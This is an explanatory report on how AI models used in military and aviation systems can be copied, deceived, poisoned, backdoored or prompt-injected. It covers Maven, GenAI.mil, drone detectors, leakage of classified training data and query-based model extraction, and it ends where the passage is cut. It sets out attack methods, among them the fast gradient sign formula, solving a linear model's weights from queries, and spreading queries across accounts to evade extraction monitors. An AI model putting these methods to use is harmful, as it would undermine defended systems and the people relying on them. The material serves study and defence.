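# Security risks of AI in military and aircraft systems

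## Where armed forces and aircraft use AI, and how it can be attacked

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. Armed forces use machine-learning models to find vehicles in drone video, match weapons to targets and draft documents. Aviation engineers want to use them for tasks such as finding the runway in a camera image. Even well-built models have two security problems. An opponent may copy a model, getting for little money what its owner spent heavily to develop, or may manipulate it, making it err when and how the opponent chooses.

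### What the models do now

Some models run on small computers aboard the vehicle itself, where there is little time for anyone to check their output. In a drone, the model takes video from a camera or infrared sensor and draws boxes around objects, each with a label and a confidence score. An operator usually acts on that output, but the autopilot may have to if jamming cuts the radio link. Anduril, an American maker of drones and surveillance towers, equips its aircraft with AI that lets them navigate hostile environments and, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, potentially strike targets with little or no human involvement. The extreme case is a missile with an imaging seeker, which turns a heat or radar image into an aim point that the steering fins respond to at once. Not all such seekers use machine learning, and manufacturers publish little about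 which do. A camera-based landing aid uses images of the ground ahead to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway, for a pilot to read or an autopilot to follow.

Decision-support systems sort information or recommend actions, and a person decides. The US military's main one is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir develops for the Pentagon. Maven draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Yellow boxes on the user's screen mark potential targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a recommender proposes a weapons platform and munition for each target. Maven is made up of sub-components, some of them models with a single job such as detecting objects in overhead imagery,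 according to Defense One (2026), so an attack on Maven would be an attack on one of its parts. It has also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to the Reuters story in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

Palantir says that humans select and approve the targets. Analysts also review the labels that the software attaches to objects, and Maven makes this review quick, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. How carefully people can check depends on the pace. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one Army corps reportedly runs its targeting with roughly 20 people. At that rate, 20 people who did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each recommendation. Harper (2026) reported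 in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, amid the conflict with Iran. In October, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all of its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

The US Air Force tried something similar for air battles in its 2025 DASH wargames, described in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). Software took in battlefield data and ranked the available weapons against each threat, usually with reasons, and human battle managers made the choice. Two vendors' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in one hour. In one test, 97 percent of the machines' recommendations were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human participants'. These are the Air Force's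 own figures, for hypothetical problems. They measure speed and soundness, but not how the software performs when someone has falsified the battlefield data.

General-purpose language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have by far the most users. The Pentagon opened its portal GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. A request and perhaps some files go in, and a draft, a summary or a piece of code comes out for the staff member to use. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the tasks. By September 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to an official whom Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes. (The Pentagon's top AI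 officer gave a figure of more than 2 million users in a single week, in Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*; the two numbers do not fit together.)

GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the purposes as synthesising data, improving understanding of a situation and supporting decisions. The same release reports hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in its first five months. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and uses tools to carry out actions. It may act on a bad output before a person can read and discard it.

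### How a model comes to be

These systems learn to recognise a tank from examples, such as photographs in which people have outlined and named each vehicle, rather than from a written definition. During training, the model computes an answer for each example using a long list of numbers called weights. A formula called the loss function scores how far that answer is from the right one, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the score. After enough rounds, the developers freeze the weights. Running the finished model on new input is called inference. The finished model is stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can run it. Nobody can find a fault in the model by reading through the file. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that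 organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights in the way they can often audit open-source software.

### Five attacks

Model extraction means copying a model exactly or reproducing what it does. An attacker can send the model many inputs, record the outputs and build a copy from them. An attacker can also extract a model through the hardware it runs on. For example, electromagnetic emissions from a chip can reveal the weights of a simple network. Vassilev and colleagues count both methods as extraction, but leave attacks on the platform around a model, such as a break-in at the server that stores it, to conventional cybersecurity. The loss to an armed force is the same, so it makes sense to count those thefts too. Extraction is often only a first step, because the attacker can then use the copy as a surrogate model to rehearse other attacks in private.

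Evasion changes the input of a finished model so that its answer comes out wrong. The weights stay as they were. A standard method from 2014, the fast gradient sign method, turns the mathematics of training around. Training computes how the loss L changes with each weight and moves the weights to lower it. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how L changes with each pixel of the image x, and moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it:

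x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

If the change to an image is small enough, a person will not notice it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces an early example of evasion in which faint noise added to a picture of a school bus made a model label it an ostrich. An enemy on the ground cannot edit the images from a drone's camera, so it has to use paint, netting or decoys.

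In data poisoning, an attacker inserts samples into a model's training data, or alters samples or labels already there. The term also covers tampering with material that a finished model draws on. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot for Army recruiters that answers from a curated store of approved guidance. Anyone who could change that store could change the chatbot's answers without touching the model.

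A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or editing the model's weights directly. In an experiment that Smith and Ingram illustrate, a yellow square on a stop sign made a model classify the sign as a speed limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or the model will misbehave often enough to raise suspicion. This rarity also lets a backdoor go undetected in ordinary testing.

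Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and documents together as text, so a model can treat a sentence planted in a document as an order from the user. NIST's taxonomy distinguishes direct injection, which the user types, from indirect injection, which is placed in material the model retrieves. Indirect injection is more worrying for a closed military network because an attacker without an account can plant instructions in a document that someone later feeds into the system. If the model is an agent, a successful injection can cause it to run code, send data out, or take other actions. Current defences do not give full protection.

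Some lists of attacks are longer than this one. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) count eleven types, including attacks that drain a system's energy and slow it down. They also criticize NIST, with some justification, for listing the same attack under several headings according to the attacker's aim. This section avoids that repetition by sorting attacks by method.

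### One drone, from training to flight

Suppose an air force orders a small reconnaissance drone that can find armoured vehicles. To build a training set, the contractor first buys satellite images, downloads a public dataset, adds video from earlier flights and pays a labelling firm to outline the vehicles. Anyone who can slip in images or change labels at this stage can poison the data. They can also plant a backdoor by adding pictures in which tanks with a particular marking are labelled "lorry".

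Few contractors train a model from scratch. A contractor may instead download one that somebody else trained on everyday photographs and adapt it. The downloaded model may already contain a backdoor or ordinary malware. In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face, a public repository, and Smith and Ingram report that others were still appearing there a year later.

A drone's computer is far less powerful than the machines used to train its AI model, so engineers shrink the model to fit by rounding its weights, typically from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. Researchers have built models that behave well until this rounding activates a hidden behaviour. An air force that tested only the full-precision version would approve such a model.

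During flight, the enemy controls what is in front of the aircraft's camera. They can change how objects look so that the model misidentifies them, which is called evasion, or show the backdoor's trigger if they know of it. An attack can aim to hide a tank, but a hundred false tank detections may work as well, because they use up the attention of whoever reads the reports.

Some drones will eventually come down in enemy territory with their model's weights on board. If the protection on those weights fails, the enemy can extract the model and use it to design paint and decoys against the rest of the fleet. Breaching the contractor's network would give the enemy the same model sooner and with less effort.

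Prompt injection can affect the language model at headquarters, which combines the drone's reports with captured documents and web posts. One of those documents or posts contains an instruction that its author wrote for the model. The drone's own model is not vulnerable to prompt injection because it labels pictures and does not follow instructions.

Finally, the video goes back to the contractor to train the next version. Vassilev and colleagues list real poisoning incidents, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and Google's Gmail spam filter, and all of them involved systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent them. A model retrained on a fleet's own footage is exposed in the same way, because the enemy parks the vehicles it learns from.

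### What the attacker knows

The formula for evasion requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them, along with the architecture and the training data, is in the white-box setting. Testers often assume this setting to find out how bad the worst case is. In the black-box setting, the attacker has only the model's answers and must infer from them which changes to the input matter. An attacker who knows nothing about the model and cannot see its answers has to train a surrogate on whatever data is available and hope that an input that fools the surrogate also fools the original. NIST's taxonomy also classes this case as black-box, but it deserves separate treatment. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge of the model, such as the architecture but not the weights.

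Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they use interfaces that are open for normal use. This is true of commercial web services but much less so of drones, which an enemy cannot freely query. An attacker probably starts with only hints from how the drones behave, but capturing a single drone can reveal both the model's architecture and its weights. With staff assistants, outsiders cannot log in to GenAI.mil, but anyone can practise attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. How far the results carry over to the military versions is uncertain.

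Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories doubt that most attackers will begin with the mathematics. Someone who already has access to the network can often get the same effect more easily by tampering with the model, its data or the software that runs it.

### Accidents, attacks and assurance

Engineers commonly use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against deliberate harm, though Kiribuchi and colleagues treat security as one part of a wider AI safety. The difference affects how far test results can be relied on. If fog makes a drone's model miss one tank in twenty, test flights in fog can measure that rate, and it will hold as long as the fog and the tanks stay the same. But an enemy who finds a paint pattern that hides a tank from the model will put it on every tank, and the measured rate will no longer predict how many tanks the model misses.

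Assurance is evidence and argument that a system is safe and secure enough for a stated use. That use must be specific enough for an air force to test, such as "finds vehicles in open country by daylight, for an analyst who checks every detection" rather than "finds tanks". To support the claim against attack, the contractor would have to show where the training data came from, test the rounded model that actually flies, and let a red team (attackers working with the owner's permission) try to break it. Mathematical proof is mostly unavailable. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. The case for a particular model therefore has to depend on testing and on what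 the rest of the system does when the model is wrong.

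## Why theft or manipulation costs more in defence and aviation

Banks and email providers face the same five attacks. The claim that armed forces and airlines have more to lose from them rests mainly on reasoning, since few incidents are public, and some of its premises are better supported than others. The attackers are states, with money, patience and access to captured equipment. A state that copies a model can rehearse against the copy indefinitely. A whole fleet uses the same model, so a deception that works against one unit can work against all of them. Models trained on secrets may reveal them. Military and flight decisions are also made quickly and are hard to reverse.

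### Attackers with a state's resources

A criminal who attacks a commercial model usually needs to make money from it, but a state can spend years preparing a deception that it will use once, at the start of a war. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, a paper from the defence company Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) argue that NATO has to assume coordinated, well-resourced and adaptive opponents, whereas most defences against extraction come from civilian settings. These defences typically monitor each account and raise an alarm when its queries look odd, but a state can spread its queries over so many accounts that no single account's queries look odd.

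Keeping a military model on an isolated network protects it in the data centre, but doesn't protect the copy in a drone that has crashed behind enemy lines or stop an enemy from painting objects to mislead the model. Isolation is still the usual answer to these risks, and a good one within those limits, because it leaves the enemy without an account on the network. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, probably most, attacks on AI, though it adds that the US Air Force's testing cannot cover every potential cyber weakness.

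The assumption that the attacker is a well-funded state fits aviation less well, because most states have airliners and passengers of their own to lose, and airlines also have to consider criminals and lone attackers with far smaller budgets. However, aviation equipment is easier to get than military equipment. Dealers sell used aircraft electronics openly, so an attacker can study them without bringing down an aircraft.

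### What a copy adds

Schwarzer and colleagues describe a stolen model as an "operational testbed". The attacker first obtains a copy by capture, a break-in or distillation (training a new model on the old one's answers). The attacker then computes inputs that make the copy fail, tests them at different distances and in different light, and discards the unreliable ones. The owner sees nothing until the attacker uses the remaining inputs in the field, because all the failed attempts happened on the attacker's own computers.

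How much the theft itself helps an attacker is a separate question. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Pentagon by the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a small image classifier that was right 73 percent of the time. They then attacked it using the fast gradient sign method, varying how much the attacker knew. An attacker without the weights had to build a surrogate model.

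| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The exact weights | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who had stolen nothing did almost as much damage as one with a perfect copy of the classifier. This seems to undermine the premise that manipulation depends on theft, but the classifier worked on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the collection may be so uniform that the attacker's surrogate model closely resembled the original. A foreign navy's infrared images of ships, taken through its own missile seekers, would be much harder to imitate.

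Both attackers fail on some images, but the one with a copy of the model knows in advance which ones. The averages don't measure this advantage. A commander deciding whether to send aircraft past an air-defence battery may value it more than the ten-percentage-point difference between the averages.

One defence is to keep spare models, each trained on a different part of the data, and to switch models after discovering a theft. RAND tested this with three models, each trained on a third of the data. An attacker who knew nothing about the models cut their accuracy to between 10 and 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. The spares were therefore nearly as vulnerable to this attacker as the single model was to one who had stolen it.

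### One model in every interceptor

Suppose an air-defence battery fires four interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all four will fail in an average of one in 10,000 engagements (0.1⁴).

Now suppose that all four run the same model, and that there is a probability q that the attacker holds an input that beats it, such as a decoy or a coating. If the attacker has one, all four fail. If not, they all fail only by bad luck:

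P = q + (1 − q)pⁿ

With q = 0.05, P is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 5 percent, which is roughly 500 times as high as before. Firing eight interceptors instead of four or halving each one's failure rate hardly changes the result, because P cannot fall below q, and ordinary reliability work does not lower q. The failures also arrive together, so the 5 percent is the chance that the defender loses every engagement until someone finds the cause, not the share of raids that get through.

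The figure of 500 assumes that accidental failures are independent, but real interceptors share weather and software faults. If conditions blind all four in 1 percent of engagements, the attacker makes total failure only about six times as likely. The 5 percent figure is also assumed rather than measured.

Using different models would help if a deception for one did not work on another. With two interceptors on each of two models, and an independent 5 percent chance that a deception beats each model, all four fail about 0.35 percent of the time. If half of the inputs that beat one model also beat the other, the figure rises to about 2.6 percent. In RAND's table, the attacker with no knowledge of the target model used inputs built on a different model, and they still worked. This suggests that attackers have less need to steal a model, and that using different models gives less protection.

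The Pentagon's office software is similarly concentrated. All of GenAI.mil's users share a handful of models, and in a January 2026 memorandum the Navy told the whole service to move to the platform by the end of April, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has called its former reliance on a single model a mistake because the supplier might fall behind its rivals, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The risk that an attacker could defeat that model would be another reason not to rely on only one.

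In aviation, every airliner of a type might carry the same AI model for landing. An attack on that model would cause fewer losses than in defence, because aircraft land one at a time and the authorities can ground the rest after the first accident. The fleet would then be out of service, perhaps for a long time, since a change to certified software needs approval.

Using different types of sensor protects a system better than using several models, because a printed pattern that confuses a camera does not affect a radar. If an attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of fooling each of three sensors, the chance of fooling all three is one in 8,000. But if the system uses a majority vote, fooling two is enough, and the attacker's chance of success rises to about one in 140.

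Zhang and colleagues use a road accident to show how voting among sensors can fail without an attacker. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car with a camera, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. RAND advises keeping a continuous record of each object, whatever its current label, rather than simply counting votes.

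### Secrets in the weights

The Pentagon has been discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises a March 2026 report in MIT Technology Review. At the time of the report, language models could read classified documents but not learn from them. Training would take place in accredited data centres, and company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon intended to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images. These precautions control who sees the data during training, but not what the finished model retains.

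Language models store some of their training text word for word, which is called memorisation. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly treat it as a property of large models in general, and that rare sequences, repeated examples and greater model size can all increase it. Safeguards on commercial products do not reliably prevent people from extracting the text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent without any bypass, and GPT-4.1 produced only 4 percent. Most attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. It is hard to say what this implies for military secrets, because passages from a famous novel appear all over the internet,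 while an intelligence report might enter the training data only once.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, come closer to the Pentagon's plan. They took existing models and trained them further on sensitive records, a step called fine-tuning. To measure memorisation they divided the records into two halves, trained a target model on one and a reference model on the other, and compared the probabilities that the two gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the target's records:

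advantage = log p(target) − log p(reference)

Both models can learn how people usually write an address, so comparing them cancels out that knowledge and leaves what the target learned from its own records alone. This advantage was larger with small training sets and high learning rates, and it kept growing long after the model had stopped improving on unseen text. Stopping training at that point removed much of the memorisation, but it helped least with rare, unpredictable details, because they barely affect the average score developers use to decide when to stop. An informant's real name and a radar's wartime frequency are both details of this kind.

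Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also propose a remedy that penalises, during training, every token whose advantage exceeds a threshold ε. If all L tokens of a phrase stay below the threshold, the target is at most e^(Lε) times as likely as the reference to produce the phrase. For four tokens and ε = 0.5 that is about seven times, which is harmless if the reference would almost never produce the phrase. In their tests the penalty brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of performance. Differential privacy, an older defence that adds noise during training, lost most of the gains from fine-tuning. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the method has yet to be shown to work at the scale of the leading commercial models.

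Theft makes leakage worse because whoever holds the weights can query the model without filters, logs or limits. Toh (2025) warns in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that adversaries with access to commercial models could reconstruct personal data from the training set. If a model was trained on intelligence reports, someone who stole its weights could recover some of those reports.

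Secrets can leak without an enemy's involvement. Intelligence agencies divide secrets into compartments, and a single model trained on all of them would remove that separation. In German's *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives the example of an Iraq analyst who could ask for the real names of informants in Asia. The alternative, part of which Raymond's company sells, is to keep the documents in access-controlled libraries and let the model look up only what the user is cleared to read. The Iraq analyst's library would then hold nothing about China, and a thief who stole the model's weights would get none of the documents.

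This is probably the best available answer, but a model can still give away what it has just read. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) put a secret word in a model's instructions and asked it to write something else. The word never appeared in the text, but all five models they tested leaked it through their choice of topic, imagery and setting, at rates of up to 79 percent. The models leaked nothing when they wrote short jokes. The same may be true of intelligence summaries, but that isn't safe to assume.

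### Little time to correct a mistake

A missile strike, unlike a bad memo, cannot be undone. The usual response to this risk is human review. At least one company's agreement with the Pentagon calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

Human review catches false detections much better than missed targets. In the scenario RAND used, AI searches the sensor feeds because people can look at only a small part of them, and people then check what the AI has flagged. They can reject a false detection, even at Maven's pace, but they never see a tank that the AI missed. Decoys can also trigger so many false detections that reviewers stop trusting the system.

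A pilot who distrusts a landing aid can usually break off the approach and try again, so an error is reversible until quite late. The pilot can also check the aid by looking out of the window in clear weather, but not in fog, when the aid would be most useful.

Plenty of military work is slower than this. Military Times reports that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete set of orders for an exercise in six weeks, work that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Six weeks is ample time to catch a planted error, but fewer people are there to notice it.

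### Whether the attacks work in the field

In 2022 RAND concluded that these attacks mostly failed outdoors, which would make the risks above less serious. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around high desert and filmed it from a drone flying at up to 400 feet. They had designed colourful patterns to hide the Jeep from three detection models whose weights they knew. When they pasted the patterns into images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed versions stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a pattern at least the size of a football field.

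They added that even a pattern that worked on 99 percent of video frames would let the model recognise a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which is enough to track it. The calculation assumes, as they acknowledge, that errors in successive frames are independent. That is doubtful, as it was for the four interceptors, because the same model processes nearly the same picture each time.

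Simple attacks often worked better than sophisticated ones. A speaker-identification model's accuracy fell from 82 percent to 70 percent under a calculated attack, to 56 percent when the researchers added static, and to 32 percent when they lowered the recording's sampling rate. The calculated attack came from work on fooling transcription, so the comparison somewhat favours the simpler methods. In a radar simulation, metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detection model's score from 57 to 32 percent, and retraining brought it back to 56 percent.

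Such results support the view that an enemy will use static, jamming or, as Smith and Ingram argue, ordinary hacking before it tries to compute inputs that deceive the model. But jamming is obvious to its victim, while a successful deception leaves the screen looking normal. An enemy can also combine the two, since a jammed drone has to rely on its own model, which the enemy can then try to deceive.

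RAND also assumed that defenders could make repairs quickly. It compared AI with radar in the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's equipment and the advantage went to whoever noticed and adapted faster. Developing a countermeasure might take days or weeks, and sending out the new software might take only hours. But noticing the attack could take any length of time, especially if the attack hides things, because the defender then sees little sign of it.

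The study covered only a few models and only attempts to hide, not decoys or attacks delivered through a network. Its findings on height apply to surveillance from far away, but a small attack drone or an imaging missile ends its flight well within 100 feet, where the printed patterns did work.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since stated in *SABER*, the web page of its programme to build a military AI red team, that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Researchers had shown that the attacks were possible, but mostly under far more controlled conditions than on a battlefield, and nobody had demonstrated them in operations. There is therefore no reliable estimate of q, the number on which the interceptor calculation depends.

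## Experiments on copying a model through its answers

Extraction by query, or copying a model from its answers alone, could raise q. It requires no break-in or captured equipment, and researchers have measured how well it works. The copy of a simple model can be exact, but the copy of a deep network, the kind of model that finds tanks or runways, is an imitation that may work well for one purpose and badly for another.

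### Solving for a simple model

Suppose a model scores how threatening a radar contact is from its speed, x₁, and its height, x₂:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker does not know the weights w₁ and w₂ or the constant b, but can work out all three with three queries by choosing the inputs and seeing the exact scores.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Score returned | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | b = 2 |
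| (1, 0) | 5 | w₁ = 5 − 2 = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | w₂ = 1 − 2 = −1 |

The attacker can now calculate the score of any contact without querying the model again. A model of this kind with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them, as long as each query adds new information. With two inputs, for example, three points on one straight line would not be enough to find all three values.

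Many simple models use logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). This barely slows the attacker, who can recover the score by calculating ln(p/(1 − p)). Rounding the probability hinders the attacker more. If the model above reported whole percentages, the second answer would be 99 percent, and the attacker would calculate w₁ as 2.6 instead of 3.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried such attacks on Amazon and BigML, two online services that trained models for customers and answered queries to them. The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a logistic regression on Amazon that read handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The slowest copy, of a BigML decision tree, took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes, most of it spent waiting for replies.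 A decision tree can't be copied by solving equations, but the confidence value in each answer identified the branch that produced it, so the researchers could map the tree branch by branch. All the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price for such predictions at the time, 50 cents per thousand, 4,013 queries would have cost about two dollars.

### Why deep networks need a surrogate

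A deep network passes its input through many layers and applies a nonlinear step between them, typically setting every negative number to zero. Which numbers become zero depends on the input, so no single set of linear equations describes the whole network. The answers also do not uniquely determine the weights, because doubling the weights that lead into one unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves every answer unchanged.

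Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, recovered small two-layer networks directly from their answers, apart from harmless differences, but they needed scores with far more decimal places than any user would want. They also proved that some networks of the same depth are infeasible to copy because they react only to inputs in a tiny region, which the attacker has to find by trial. If ten pixels with 256 brightness levels each define the region, the search could take 256¹⁰ queries, about a million billion billion. A backdoor trigger might lie in such a region, so a copy built from ordinary queries could easily lack the backdoor.

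Attackers copy a model by training a surrogate on its answers. They collect unlabelled images, send them to the original model and use its answers as labels. They then train their own network on the labelled images, usually starting from a public model that already recognises everyday objects. Some attackers add further rounds, using images for which the surrogate's predictions are least certain. The same approach works on language models. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes distilling them through ordinary questions and answers.

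An early and influential example is Knockoff Nets, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published in 2019. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how it copied image classifiers by sending them public pictures that could be quite unlike the owner's training data. This undermined the idea that an owner could protect a model by keeping the training data secret. A second program learned by trial and error which pictures were worth sending. But Knockoff Nets was designed only to produce a copy that did the original's job well, which is not enough for someone planning to deceive the original.

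### Copying the skill without the mistakes

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy gets right. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. A thief who wants a working tank detector cares about accuracy and would prefer a copy without the original's errors. Fidelity matters to someone using the copy to rehearse an attack on the original, because the attack exploits those errors and the copy has to share them.

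*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports 180 attacks on each of three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs that RAND also used. The attacker saw only the label that the model chose. In one of the strongest attacks, the copy had the original's architecture and learned from 45,000 images in the original's training set. It agreed with the original on 93.5 percent of 10,000 test images. Of the 639 images that the original got wrong, the copy made the same mistake on only about 135 and classified about 450 correctly. The copy was more accurate than the original, at 96.7 percent against 93.6, but because it avoided most of the original's mistakes, it was a poor guide to the original's weaknesses.

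Across the three classifiers, the best-informed copies matched 95 to 98 percent of the original's correct answers and 21 to 51 percent of its mistakes. The match was worst when the copy started from a public pre-trained model and the original did not. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that this difference was the cause. If so, an attacker would benefit from knowing how the owner trained the model. They also found that more accurate originals are easier to copy, because they make fewer of the mistakes that copies often fail to reproduce. Defenders can hardly use this finding, since they would have to make their models less accurate.

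Knowing how a model was trained does not fully close the gap between the copy and the original. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and settings, but fidelity peaked at 93.4 percent. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so two runs with the same data and settings produce models that make mistakes on different images.

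These are all mistakes on ordinary photographs, whereas an attacker uses evasion to cause new mistakes. Transferability, the share of inputs designed to fool the copy that also fool the original, is a more direct measure. Jagielski and colleagues expect it to rise with fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues measured it at between 0 and 16 percent, and attribute the low scores to their method, which makes only minute changes to an image. RAND's attacker, who had stolen nothing, did far more damage with another method. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* and found twelve papers that report transferability. The papers' limits on how much a pixel could change ranged from 1 to 90 percent of its full brightness range, so their scores can't be compared.

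A copy made from a model's answers is probably good enough for testing large, visible changes but unreliable for testing subtle ones. Paint and netting are large, visible changes, so this weakness is less reassuring for an army than for the owner of a web service.

### How many queries, and what the attacker had to know

The images an attacker can send affect the copy's fidelity more than the number of queries does. The figures below show the fidelity that Oliynyk and colleagues achieved against one of their three classifiers when it returned only labels.

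| Queries | Images from the original's training set | Similar public images | Computer-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

A thousand of the owner's images produced a more faithful copy than 45,000 generated ones. The copy's architecture mattered much less than the choice of images. With few queries, a network smaller than the original often made the better copy, so an owner gains little by keeping the original's architecture secret.

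Generated images also led the attacker to overestimate how closely the copy matched the original. After 10,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 92 percent of the generated images held back for checking, but on only 73 percent of real ones. A foreign intelligence service with no real imagery from the sensor it wants to deceive could build a copy but would have no sound way of telling how good it was.

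Still, attacks that work without real data now need fewer queries. Earlier attacks of this kind often used millions, in some cases 30 million. The 2025 attack reached 79 percent fidelity with 10,000 queries, using carefully chosen images. It relied on Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on many pictures of everyday objects, but Oliynyk and colleagues note in their review that helpful public models are not equally available for every task.

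Recent experiments still allow the attacker many queries. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026), the attacker sees only labels, starts with ten images per class and may send 102,400 queries. Tramèr and colleagues saw Amazon reply in a tenth of a second, and at that rate the queries would take less than three hours.

These numbers are hard to compare or to apply to military models. Of the 47 papers on copying image classifiers that the review covers, 38 used CIFAR-10 and 21 used handwritten digits, and no more than 11 made the same assumption about what the attacker knows. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its answers, does not rank extraction methods across papers because the comparisons change several conditions at once. The method does work on larger models. Jagielski and colleagues used part of a public set of 1.3 million images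 to attack a classifier trained on a billion private ones. But none of the collections most often used in this research is military, and results from small images of animals and vehicles are weak evidence of how many queries it would take to copy a targeting model.

### Catching a coordinated attacker

Owners who cannot prevent a model from being copied can try to detect the copying. Schwarzer and colleagues tested PRADA, a monitor from 2018, and presented the results in Bath in May 2026 at a military communications conference organised by a NATO-linked technical committee. PRADA measures the distances between an account's successive queries and raises an alarm when they depart from the bell-shaped pattern of normal use. In this test, it needed at least 50 queries from an account before it could assess the account.

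Two numbers describe a monitor. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and recall is the share of malicious queries that it flags. F1 combines them:

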